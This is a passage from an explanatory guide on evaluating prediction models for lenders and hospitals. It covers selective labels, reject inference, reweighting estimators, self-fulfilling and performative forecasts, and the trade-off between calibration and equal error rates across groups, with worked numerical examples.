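The most realistic stress test uses a past shock. The tester fits the model only to records from before the shock, then applies it to people assessed during and after the shock, as Lee did with the pandemic. For a lender, the periods around 2008 and 2020 are natural choices. The Nykredit test left out 2020, which would have been its most informative year. But past shocks are few, and each represents only one combination of events. A model that did well in 2020, when many governments supported people's incomes, might still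 do poorly in a recession without such support.

Testers can simulate changes that have not happened yet. They can resample patients to make the outcome rarer, as in the esophagus competition, or change the mix of customers. Data faults are also common and easy to simulate. Testers can delete an input, delay laboratory results by two hours or fill a field with zeros, then count how many decisions change.

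For concept shift, the tester can work backwards from the decision. The earlier lender earns 100 on a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default. If 5% of its approved borrowers default, it makes an average of 50 per loan, and it breaks even if the rate doubles to 10%. Kiefer and Mayock cite a study in which a model fitted to subprime loans from 2003 underpredicted defaults on loans from 2006 by about 40%. An error of that size would put the lender's true default rate at 8.3% and cut its average profit to 17 per loan. The lender can't know how likely such an error is, but it can decide whether it has enough capital to survive one.

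The last safeguard is a rule for withholding forecasts from people unlike those in the data used to develop the model. Azizmalayeri and colleagues recommend such a rule when a hospital has few of these patients, as at two of the five in their study. When a hospital has many, they recommend adapting the model instead, because withholding would leave a large share of patients without a forecast.

A withholding rule needs as much testing as the model. With the cut-off used in the heart-valve study, about 10% of patients would get no forecast even if nothing had changed, and the hospital has to decide what staff will do for them. With a 10% risk threshold, checking them all makes sense if more than 10% deteriorate, but checking none is better if only 4% do. The screen should show clearly that there is no forecast, since staff could mistake a missing alert for a sign of low risk. Testers should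 calculate the net benefit for everyone, including patients without forecasts. Otherwise, a developer could improve a model's results just by withholding forecasts in difficult cases.

Such a rule can't detect concept shift, because the people affected may look ordinary. In a 12-week illustration by Leest and colleagues, even their combined method missed a sharp fall in performance in the eighth week, when the share of customers canceling almost doubled. Only outcomes can reveal this kind of change, and a default can take up to a year to record. Lenders can get an earlier, rougher warning by comparing missed payments in the first few months with those of previous borrowers who had the same forecasts.

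## Outcomes that past decisions hide or change

Past decisions keep some outcomes out of the data and change others. A lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a hospital doesn't find out the result of a test it never ordered. A patient who survived because of early treatment can look, in the data, like one who was never in much danger.

### People whose outcomes nobody sees

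Researchers call outcomes selective labels when they are available only for people selected by an earlier decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that when a bank tests a default model, it measures the model's error only among approved borrowers, although it will use the model on everyone who applies. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the test data come from the same decision process that the new system is supposed to improve.

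*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that never occur. If a doctor doesn't order a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart muscle, the patient's troponin level is still either high or normal. If a lender refuses a loan, however, there is no repayment record to find. The tester has to estimate whether the applicant would have repaid, which also depends on the size and price of the loan they would have received.

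Approved borrowers can fall behind on repayments much less often than applicants as a whole would. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 applicants Monedo accepted in the normal way, 39% fell at least three months behind. Of the 1,967 it approved at random, 66% did.

In a simulation by the same researchers, about 1.4% of the people a model would approve defaulted when it was tested on previously accepted applicants. When the model chose from a representative group of new applicants, about 21% of those it approved defaulted.

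### Reject inference

Lenders have long tried to fill this gap with reject inference, estimating outcomes for refused applicants and adding them to the development data. The crudest version counts every refused applicant as a defaulter. Hard cutoff augmentation fits a model to approved borrowers, applies it to refused applicants, and counts those whose predicted risk exceeds a chosen cutoff as defaulters. Parceling divides refused applicants into score bands and randomly labels some in each band as defaulters, at a rate the lender chooses, usually higher than the rate for approved borrowers with similar scores.

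None of these methods provides new information about the refused applicants. In the previous section's mortgage example, the careful lender turned away applicants with insecure jobs, who had a 30% risk of default, although their credit scores matched those of approved borrowers with a 5% risk. Extending the old model to the refused applicants will put their risk at 5%, and the refitted model will repeat the error while appearing to have more evidence behind it. Parceling gives the right answer only if the lender happens to guess 30%.

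*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes the "acid test" of reject inference methods as a comparison on both applicants who would normally be accepted and those who would normally be rejected, using their real outcomes. Few lenders have the data for this test, but Monedo had approved some applicants at random, which allowed Kozodoi and colleagues to run it. The last column of the table averages results over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

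| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Default rate among those the model would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Leave them out, but reweight approved borrowers | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Kozodoi and colleagues' own method, bias-aware self-learning, excludes refused applicants who are very similar to approved borrowers or very different from them. It then labels only the remaining applicants for whom a simple model gives a confident forecast. This method did best, but most established methods hardly improved on leaving refused applicants out. The researchers conclude that reject inference has modest potential and that lenders have more to gain from better tests.

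One proposed test uses the default probabilities from a model the lender has already used. For each refused applicant, the tester randomly assigns "default" or "no default" according to that model's probability. The tester then scores the new model on accepted and refused applicants together, repeats both steps many times and averages the results. At Monedo, the typical error in the estimated AUC was 0.011, compared with 0.123 for a test on accepted applicants alone.

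This is a big improvement, but Monedo was a favorable case because its approvals were fully automated, so loan officers' private impressions played little part. When the researchers simulated staff overriding the model based on a hidden factor, the method became less accurate but remained much better than ignoring refused applicants.

### Approving some applicants at random

When a lender approves some applicants at random, it can observe outcomes for people it would normally refuse. Approval also no longer depends on anything a loan officer knew but didn't record.

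Random approvals cost money, however. The earlier lender earns 100 on a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default. If it approves 500 applicants with a 30% risk of default, it loses an average of 200 on each, or 100,000 in all. Approving 500 applicants with a 12% risk would cost only 10,000. The lender can therefore give applicants near its threshold a higher chance of random approval than those far above it. It has to record each person's chance and weight the results accordingly, so a borrower who had a 1-in-20 chance of approval counts as 20 people.

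Approving loans at random can also harm borrowers. About two thirds of those Monedo approved this way fell behind on their payments. The choice is often easier for hospitals. For example, running a troponin test on a random sample of patients who have already given blood costs little and puts them at little risk, although someone must be ready to act on an abnormal result.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

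When no approvals were made at random, a tester can sometimes use differences between decision-makers. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes this as a way to avoid filling in every missing outcome.

Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each of two loan officers. The lenient officer approves 900. The strict officer approves 700, of whom 49 default. The tester takes the lenient officer's 900 borrowers, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 200 with the highest forecast risk of default. If 35 of the remaining 700 defaulted, using the forecasts this way would have led to 14 fewer defaults than the strict officer had at the same approval rate.

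The comparison works only if applications are assigned to the officers at random. If the strict officer handles the difficult applications, a higher default rate is weak evidence about that officer's judgment. The test also can't cover the 100 applicants whom the lenient officer refused, so it evaluates the model only as an extra filter after that officer's decisions. A model that would approve many of those 100 people remains largely untested.

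Hospitals may not have this option. When doctors withdraw life support from an unconscious patient, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered, and patients whose doctors continue treatment for longer may not be comparable. The neurological study instead separates patients whose outcomes are certain from those whose outcomes are not. It applies standard measures to the first group and asks experts to judge what would have happened to the second. The experts can only make informed guesses, and they could share the pessimism that led the doctors to withdraw life support.

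### Correcting for hidden outcomes and new populations together

When a lender wants to use a model on a new population, its past outcomes cover only the borrowers it approved, and its new applicants differ from its past ones. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to correct for both problems before the model goes into use.

They estimate the target risk, which is the model's average error in the target population. The error can be any measure that scores one person at a time, such as the squared error behind the Brier score. The tester needs inputs for everyone in both populations but outcomes only for the people selected in the source population. The method makes four assumptions:

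- **Selection on recorded inputs.** Among source applicants with the same inputs, approval is unrelated to whether they would default.
- **Covariate shift.** People with the same inputs have the same chance of default in both populations.
- **Positivity.** Every kind of source applicant had some chance of approval.
- **Overlap.** No kind of person is vastly more common in the target population than in the source population.

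Together, these assumptions connect an error nobody can observe to one the lender can. By covariate shift, the model's average error for people with inputs x is the same in the target population as in the source population. By selection on recorded inputs, it is also the same among approved source applicants as among all source applicants with those inputs. The tester can therefore measure the error among approved borrowers of each kind and average it over the target population's mix. The same quantity can also be written as a weighted average:

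Target risk = average over all source applicants of w(x) × (D / π(x)) × L

Here w(x) is the importance weight from the previous section, D is 1 for approved applicants and 0 for others, π(x) is the approval rate for applicants with inputs x, and L is the model's error. Dividing by the approval rate gives each approved borrower extra weight to represent similar applicants whom the lender refused.

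Suppose a lender had 2,000 applicants, half with established credit histories and half with little credit history, known as thin files. It approved 90% of the established applicants and 10% of the thin-file applicants. A model's yes-or-no forecasts were wrong for 5% of the established borrowers and 20% of the thin-file borrowers. The lender now wants to use the model in a market where 30% of applicants are established and 70% have thin files.

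| Correction | Established applicants' share of the test | Thin-file applicants' share of the test | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 6.5% |
| Shift only | 79% | 21% | 8.1% |
| Selection only | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Both | 30% | 70% | 15.5% |

The raw test has 45 errors among 900 established borrowers and 20 among 100 thin-file borrowers, an error rate of 65 / 1,000 = 6.5%. Correcting only for the shift weights established borrowers by 0.6 and thin-file borrowers by 1.4, which would be right if the test had equal numbers of each. It has nine established borrowers for every thin-file one, so the estimate barely rises. Correcting only for selection restores the old applicants' 50/50 mix, but the new market has a different mix.

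With both corrections, each established borrower has a weight of 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 and each thin-file borrower a weight of 1.4 / 0.1 = 14. The weighted errors are 45 × 0.67 + 20 × 14 = 310, and 310 / 2,000 = 15.5%. The lender should expect an error rate more than twice the one in its raw test. The estimate is imprecise because it relies heavily on 100 thin-file borrowers, and its 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 21%.

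With many inputs, the tester has to estimate the weights with models, and those may be wrong. Ulichney and Coston therefore use a doubly robust estimator, which combines the weights with a second model that predicts the error for each kind of person:

Estimate = average predicted error in the target population + weighted average of (actual error − predicted error) among approved source applicants

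The second average divides by the total number of source applicants, as in the earlier formula. Suppose the error model wrongly predicts 10% for thin-file applicants. The first part is then 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.5%. But approved thin-file borrowers had 10 percentage points more errors than predicted. With the right weights, this adds 100 × 14 × 10 / 2,000 = 7 points, which brings the estimate back to 15.5%. If the error model is right and the weights are wrong, the second part averages zero and the estimate is still 15.5%. If the error model is wrong and the thin-file weight is also wrong, at only 7, the second part corrects only half of the shortfall and the estimate is 12%.

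Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to US intensive care units. They trained models at one hospital and estimated the models' error at three others whose patients differed in age, race and ethnicity. In the first experiment, they used real patients' inputs but simulated the outcomes, so they knew the right answer. Older patients were at higher risk, and their outcomes were more likely to be hidden.

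The combined estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Correcting only for the shift overestimated the error at all three. The combined estimator was also among the best on total error, which includes random variation as well as bias. However, a simpler method did about as well at two hospitals, and the intervals at the third were too wide to show which method was best.

The second experiment used real outcomes from four laboratory tests, including troponin. Each outcome was known only for patients whose clinicians had ordered that test. For BNP, an indicator of heart strain, the raw test and the selection-only correction gave significantly lower error estimates than the combined method at two of the three hospitals. The true error for untested patients is unknown, so the experiment shows that the choice of method matters but not which estimate was right.

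The evidence from lending is less encouraging. Kozodoi and colleagues adapted a doubly robust estimator to Monedo's data. Its typical error for the Brier score was 0.051, compared with 0.031 for a plain test on accepted applicants. They attribute this result to the 2,409 inputs, which made errors hard to predict, and to the changes needed to apply the method to loans. The study used a different version of the estimator and covered only one lender, but its result is a good reason to check any such correction against a few hundred random approvals.

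### When loan officers know more than the records

In the worked example, suppose officers interviewed thin-file applicants and approved only those with secure jobs, but didn't record what they learned. Suppose also that the model is wrong for 20% of the approved thin-file applicants and would be wrong for 35% of the refused ones. Its error rate for all thin-file applicants is then 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 35% = 33.5%. In the new market, its overall error rate is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 33.5% = 25%. The corrected estimate is still 15.5%, and the lender can't tell from its data that this is too low.

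A doubly robust estimator doesn't help here, because both of its parts rely on the same assumption about recorded inputs. When Ulichney and Coston simulated a hidden factor of this kind, every estimator became more biased as the factor grew stronger. Their own estimator was among the best when violations of the assumption were mild or moderate.

The assumptions about selection and positivity are also hard to satisfy together. If a lender follows a fixed cutoff on a risk score, its records fully explain its decisions, but nobody above the cutoff is approved, so there are no outcomes to reweight for those applicants. Loan officers who make exceptions provide some of those outcomes, but they often don't record their reasons. Approving some of these applicants at random avoids both problems, because the lender observes their outcomes and unrecorded reasons don't affect who is chosen.

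Without them, an evaluator may only be able to report a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) takes this approach when a decision-maker sees more than the recorded data. If the lender in the example assumes nothing about refused applicants, the model's error rate in the new market could be anywhere from 3% to 69%. If the lender assumes that the rate for refused thin-file applicants is between 20% and 40%, and that refused established applicants resemble approved ones, the range narrows to 15.5% to 28%. The lender can then ask whether the model would still be worth using at 28%.

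### Treatment that makes patients look safer

When treatment works, hospital records also hide how patients would have fared without it. The best-known example comes from 1990s research on forecasting pneumonia deaths, which Rich Caruana and colleagues later publicized. A rule-based model fitted to patient records rated people with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), the pattern was real because doctors considered patients with asthma very high risk, treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. These patients also tended to seek help sooner. But the plan was to treat low-risk patients outside the hospital, so relying on the model could have led hospitals to send home the people whom intensive treatment was keeping alive.

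In a hypothetical group of 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, 900 receive intensive treatment and 72 of them die, while 20 of the other 100 die. If the death rate is 11% among patients without asthma, compared with 9.2% for this group, a model will correctly rate asthma patients as lower risk under current care. An out-of-sample test at the same hospital would confirm this, because doctors would still be treating most asthma patients intensively. If the hospital stopped that treatment because of the model, the death rate among asthma patients could rise to 20%.

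Caruana (2022) argues that whether such a model is correct depends on its use. The pneumonia model suits an insurer well, because an insurer wants to know how many customers will die or need care under normal treatment, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs a different forecast.

Removing asthma from the inputs would not have solved the problem, because the records also made patients with chest pain or heart disease look safer, probably for similar reasons. The researchers decided against using a more accurate neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same misleading patterns, and nobody could inspect its rules to find the others.

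### A harmful model that still looks accurate

Once staff act on a model's forecasts, they can change the outcomes used to judge the model. A self-fulfilling forecast makes the predicted outcome more likely, while a self-defeating forecast makes it less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that forecasts which patients will be readmitted and then helps them avoid readmission. More of these forecasts turn out to be wrong as the help becomes more effective.

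van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model to forecast survival for six months from how fast the tumor is growing, then reserves treatment for the patients with the best forecasts. Those patients have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it was helping.

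Suppose there are 1,000 patients of each kind. With treatment, 60% of those with slow-growing tumors and 40% of those with fast-growing tumors survive six months. Without it, survival stays at 60% in the slow-growing group but falls to 20% in the fast-growing group. If a model gives only two different forecasts, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Before the change, both are 60%, so the AUC is 0.60. Afterwards, 600 of the 800 survivors and 400 of the 1,200 patients who die have slow-growing tumors, so sensitivity is 75%, specificity is 67%, and the AUC rises to 0.71.

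The opposite can happen with a useful model. Suppose 1,000 high-risk patients each have a 40% chance of a heart attack and 1,000 low-risk patients each have a 10% chance. A hospital that previously treated nobody starts treating the high-risk group, and that group's heart attack rate falls to 15%.

| | Radiotherapy model | Heart attack model |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or heart attacks before, per 2,000 patients | 1,000 | 500 |
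| Deaths or heart attacks after | 1,200 | 250 |
| AUC before | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| AUC after | 0.71 | 0.56 |

A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the model that cost 200 lives and withdraw the one that prevented 250 heart attacks.

The general proof works the same way. It covers two groups of patients at a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one, and assumes the mix of patients stays the same. Using the model then changes treatment for only one group. The AUC rises if that group's outcomes move further from the other group's, and falls if they move closer. Whether a rise or fall is good or bad depends on which group's outcomes changed.

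| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises, the model was | If the AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good forecasts | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with good forecasts | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk patients | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk patients | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

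van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations, in which harmful models sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. They don't recommend using the table to approve new models. It is a way to look for harm after a hospital has already put a model into use without a proper test, and real hospitals rarely treated everyone or no one before.

In the same setting, the researchers proved that a model can be well calibrated both before and after its introduction only if treatment stayed the same or the changes in treatment had no effect. A well-calibrated model that improves decisions must therefore lose calibration. The direction of the error can suggest whether the changes helped or harmed patients. The radiotherapy model forecast 40% survival for a group in which 20% survived, which could mean that the changes did harm. But an influx of sicker patients could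 produce the same error, so testers also need to know how treatment changed.

These results are theoretical, but the decisions they describe are common. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model for ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose forecast chance of survival is below 10%, it might exclude all patients who have had stem-cell transplants. Even if the technology improved enough to save these patients, the hospital's records would not show the improvement, because none of them would have received ECMO.

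A self-fulfilling forecast is a problem even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts a forecast as self-fulfilling even if it changes only how the outcome comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment after a forecast of death, the record shows a death whether or not the patient would have lived with treatment, so they can't learn which forecasts were right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. A model would then learn less from its own effects, but the hospital would need to record which decisions the forecasts influenced, and it might have few other outcomes left to learn from.

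### When the forecast sets the price of a loan

In lending, a forecast can change the outcome by affecting the interest rate. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) described this kind of feedback mathematically. They call a forecast performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A model should then be judged by its performative risk, its average error on the outcomes that follow from using it.

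Suppose 8% of a group of borrowers would default at the lender's basic interest rate. The lender charges more as the forecast rises, and each percentage point of forecast risk adds 0.2 points to the default rate:

Default rate = 8% + 0.2 × forecast

The lender's first model forecasts 8%. The higher interest rate pushes defaults up to 9.6%, so the lender refits the model and forecasts 9.6%. Defaults rise to 9.92%, then 9.98%, and settle at 10%. At that point the forecast is right, and refitting no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. But 2 in every 100 borrowers now default because of the interest rate the model led the lender to charge.

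Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data produced by using such a model never contradict it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) notes that if a model forecast lower default risk and loans were therefore cheaper, some of the same borrowers could repay. The lender in the example would not see this in its calibration plot.

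Refitting doesn't always settle down. If each point of forecast risk added 1.2 points to the default rate, the forecast would climb from 8% to 17.6%, then to 29.1%, and keep rising. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss function curves around its minimum, and β measures how strongly the loss function's slope responds to a change in the data. The model's effect on the data therefore has to be weak enough for each refit to correct more error than it creates.

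A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest performative risk. At the stable point, the Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090. If the lender instead forecast 0% for everyone and charged the basic rate, 8% would default and the Brier score would be 0.080. The score would improve, even though the forecast would be wrong, because the outcome would be easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Steering helps borrowers in this example, but the radiotherapy model made outcomes easier to predict by making them worse.

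A lender's default rate can rise after it raises interest rates, even if the increase causes no one to default. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) models a market in which safer borrowers are more likely to leave when interest rates rise. Suppose 800 borrowers have a 5% risk of default and 200 have a 20% risk, for an average of 8%. If half of the safer borrowers go elsewhere, the average among the remaining 600 is 10%, although nobody's risk has changed. The default rate is the same as in the earlier pricing example, but here lowering the interest rate would bring back safer borrowers instead of preventing defaults.

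*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes one possible fix, which is to forecast default separately for each interest rate the lender might charge. A borrower might have an 8% risk of default at one rate and 10% at another. To estimate this difference, the lender needs data on similar borrowers who were charged different rates for reasons unrelated to their risk, which usually means varying some rates at random. The survey describes borrowers who change their behavior to get a better score, such as by altering their payment patterns, as harder to deal with.

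Hidden and changed outcomes can also reinforce each other. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies lenders that refit their models using only approved applicants. In its simplest example, all applicants would repay, but the lender approves only one type, which makes up 10% of applicants. Refitting on their repayments raises the model's predicted probability of repayment for that type. Because the model has only one adjustable number, refitting also raises the predicted probability of default for the other 90%. The lender never approves those applicants, so its data never include the repayments that would correct the prediction.

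Their remedy assigns each refused applicant a range for the chance of repaying, then fits the model to a cautious estimate of its error across those ranges. They proved a limit on how far each update can be from the one the lender would make with complete data, and this limit shrinks as the ranges narrow. In a simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as refitting with every outcome known. A lender still has to justify its ranges, and a range of 0% to 100% is certain to contain the true chance but is not very informative.

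### Forecasting the risk without treatment

A doctor deciding whether to treat someone needs two forecasts, one with the treatment and one without, because the difference between them is the expected benefit. In the radiotherapy example, six-month survival for patients with slow-growing tumors is 60% with or without treatment, but for those with fast-growing tumors, treatment raises it from 20% to 40%. A hospital with both forecasts would have kept treating patients with fast-growing tumors. A patient's risk, high or low, doesn't by itself show whether a treatment will help.

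A forecast of the risk "if untreated" requires a precise definition of "untreated." For the pneumonia patients, it could mean ordinary hospital care or going home with tablets, and the risks of each might be very different. The inputs must also be recorded before treatment begins, since a later blood pressure reading may reflect the treatment.

The remaining requirements are much the same as for refused borrowers, because the untreated outcome is hidden for everyone who was treated. Every kind of patient must have had some chance of going untreated, and the records must include whatever influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. In the asthma example, a developer could estimate the untreated risk from the 100 patients who did not receive intensive treatment, 20 of whom died. But if doctors withheld intensive treatment from them because they looked less ill in ways nobody recorded,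 the untreated risk for the other 900 would be higher than 20%.

If the hospital never sent an asthma patient home, its records can't show how dangerous that would be. Caruana points out that collecting the missing data would be unethical, so the hospital has to rely on medical knowledge and should not let the model recommend sending these patients home.

Large randomized trials of the treatment are the best source of data, provided they recorded enough about patients beforehand. Patients were assigned to treatment at random, so a tester can compare the forecasts directly with outcomes in the untreated group. With ordinary records, the tester has to weight untreated patients to represent all patients, using the same method as for approved borrowers. Comparing the forecasts with all patients' recorded outcomes would be a mistake, because a correct forecast of untreated risk should be too high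 for patients whose treatment worked.

Once the model is in use, the hospital should record each forecast, what staff did in response and what happened to the patient. A fall in the AUC with more treatment and fewer deaths might be good news, while a stable AUC with less treatment and more deaths should prompt an urgent review. These records can't separate the model's effect from the effects of other changes at the hospital, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns some caregivers to use the model.

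## Errors that fall more heavily on some groups

A model can be well calibrated across everyone tested and still mislead staff about a particular group. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) shows this with an invented example of a hospital that treats anyone with a forecast risk of 10% or more. The model looks useful for men and women combined, but it leads to worse decisions for each group than a simple rule would.

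| | Forecast 5% (not treated) | Forecast 15% (treated) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 2,000 men, 2% have the outcome | 1,000 men, 9% have the outcome |
| Women | 1,000 women, 11% have the outcome | 1,000 women, 21% have the outcome |
| Everyone | 3,000 people, 5% have the outcome | 2,000 people, 15% have the outcome |

Both forecasts are exactly right for men and women combined, and the model has a higher net benefit than treating everybody or nobody. But by its own threshold, the hospital should treat all women and no men, because the women the model leaves untreated have an 11% risk and the men it selects for treatment have a 9% risk.

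Some groups can get worse forecasts for several reasons. If a group supplies only 5% of the development data, the model mostly learns patterns from everyone else, and large errors for that group hardly change the overall score. A group's inputs may also be noisier. A borrower with one credit card and a year of history gives a lender less information than one with a mortgage and 20 years of payments. The same input or outcome may also be measured differently across groups, for example when a medical device is less accurate for some patients or when some lenders don't report missed payments to credit bureaus.

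### Testing each group

Within each group, testers can repeat the earlier checks of calibration, ranking, error rates at the decision threshold, and net benefit. Each result needs a confidence interval and the number of people and events it is based on. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) found 63 fairness measures in the literature, only one of which assessed clinical usefulness. They also found that researchers paid too little attention to uncertainty.

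Checking whether errors fall more heavily on some groups takes more than one measure. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports a ratio of observed to expected outcomes of 1.00 for Black patients, White patients, women and men. But the average gap between forecast and observed risk was larger for Black patients, at 1.5 percentage points compared with 0.8 to 1.2 for the other groups. In the ratio, overestimates for some Black patients had canceled out underestimates for others.

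A lower score for one group may not be the model's fault. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a model that forecasts death within 30 days of intensive care had an AUC of 0.897 overall but 0.853 for patients aged 80 or over. Older patients may be harder to rank because more of them are at high risk. The calibration gap of 2.4 percentage points among 895 Black patients is easier to act on because recalibration could remove it. If about 10% of those patients died, the gap's standard error would be about 1 percentage point, so the gap is probably real, but the researchers checked many groups without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

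Tests often include too few people from a small group to show how accurate the forecasts are for that group. Suppose a test has 10,000 patients, 500 of whom belong to a minority group, and 5% of patients in every group have the outcome. If the forecasts are right on average, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of observed to expected outcomes is 0.92 to 1.09 for all patients but 0.68 to 1.47 for the minority group, which has only 25 patients with the outcome. If the model identifies 20 of those 25, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in the group is about 61% to 91%. Finding "no significant difference" in such a test is therefore very weak evidence that the model works equally well for the minority group.

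Testers also have to decide which groups to examine, and a model may perform worst for a group nobody thought to check, such as older women with diabetes. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) uses decision trees to find groups where a model's performance differs from its average, then checks whether the same differences appear in separate data. It suggests a minimum group size of 50 as a practical balance between getting reliable results and including small groups. But if 5% of patients die, a group of 50 will have only about two or three deaths, so a hospital should treat a difference found in a group that small as a reason to collect more data.

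### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Much of the theory came from a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. Defenders of the score replied, also correctly, that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

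Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- The forecasts are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average forecast in each group.
- People who don't have the outcome get the same average forecast in each group.

They proved that a model can meet all three only if its forecasts are perfect or the groups have the same outcome rate. Suppose people with the outcome get an average forecast of s₁ and people without it an average of s₀. In a calibrated group with outcome rate p, the average forecast must equal p:

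p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀

Rearranging gives:

p / (1 − p) = s₀ / (1 − s₁)

A forecast is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people given a score of 0.3 go on to have the outcome. When a forecast is calibrated in two groups, and the average score is the same in both groups for people who have the outcome and also for people who don't, the outcome rate must be the same in both groups. The only exception is a perfect forecast, which gives a score of 1 to everyone who has the outcome and 0 to everyone else. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that meeting these conditions approximately requires nearly perfect forecasts or nearly equal outcome rates.

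Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a similar conflict for yes-or-no decisions:

False positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and refuses everyone its model flags. In both groups, the model flags 70% of the people who would default, and 40% of the people it flags would default, which means its positive predictive value (PPV) is 40%.

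| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 100 |
| Refused | 350 | 175 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 210 | 105 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 26% | 12% |

A good borrower in group A is more than twice as likely to be refused as one in group B. The lender could reduce the refusal rate for good borrowers in group A to 12% while keeping the predictive value at 40%, but the model would then identify only 31% of that group's defaulters. If it identified 70% of defaulters and refused 12% of good borrowers in both groups, refused applicants would have a 60% risk of default in group A and a 40% risk in group B.

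The same arithmetic applies in hospitals. In *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the AUC was 0.81 both for patients aged 65 or over and for younger patients, but 56% of the older patients were admitted, compared with 31% of the younger ones. If a model caught 80% of admissions in each group and 70% of the patients it flagged were admitted, it would wrongly flag 44% of the older patients who were not admitted and 16% of the younger ones.

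### Which to prefer

The main argument for calibration is that a forecast should mean the same thing for everyone. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that if it doesn't, decisions based on the forecast are less justified for one group. A doctor or loan officer who notices the difference also has a reason to treat people with the same score differently because of their group.

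Supporters of equal error rates argue that someone who would have repaid a loan does not deserve a higher chance of refusal because others in their group default more often. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026), which studies default forecasts across income groups, uses one version of this standard, testing whether the model identifies the same share of actual defaults in each group.

In medicine, the case for equal error rates is weaker, because a hospital can equalize them by making forecasts worse for the group that was better served. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, call this levelling down. They propose comparing how well off each group is with and without the model:

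Subgroup net benefit = 1 − outcome rate + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the share of harm that treatment prevents. A group in which nobody has the outcome scores 1, and a group in which everybody has it and nobody is treated scores 0. The researchers applied this score to models that forecast type 2 diabetes within five years, using data from 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Patients with a predicted risk above 15% would join a diet and exercise program, which the researchers assumed would prevent 58% of cases. The table gives the scores per 10,000 people.

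| Ethnic group | Nobody joins the program | Model that includes ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 |

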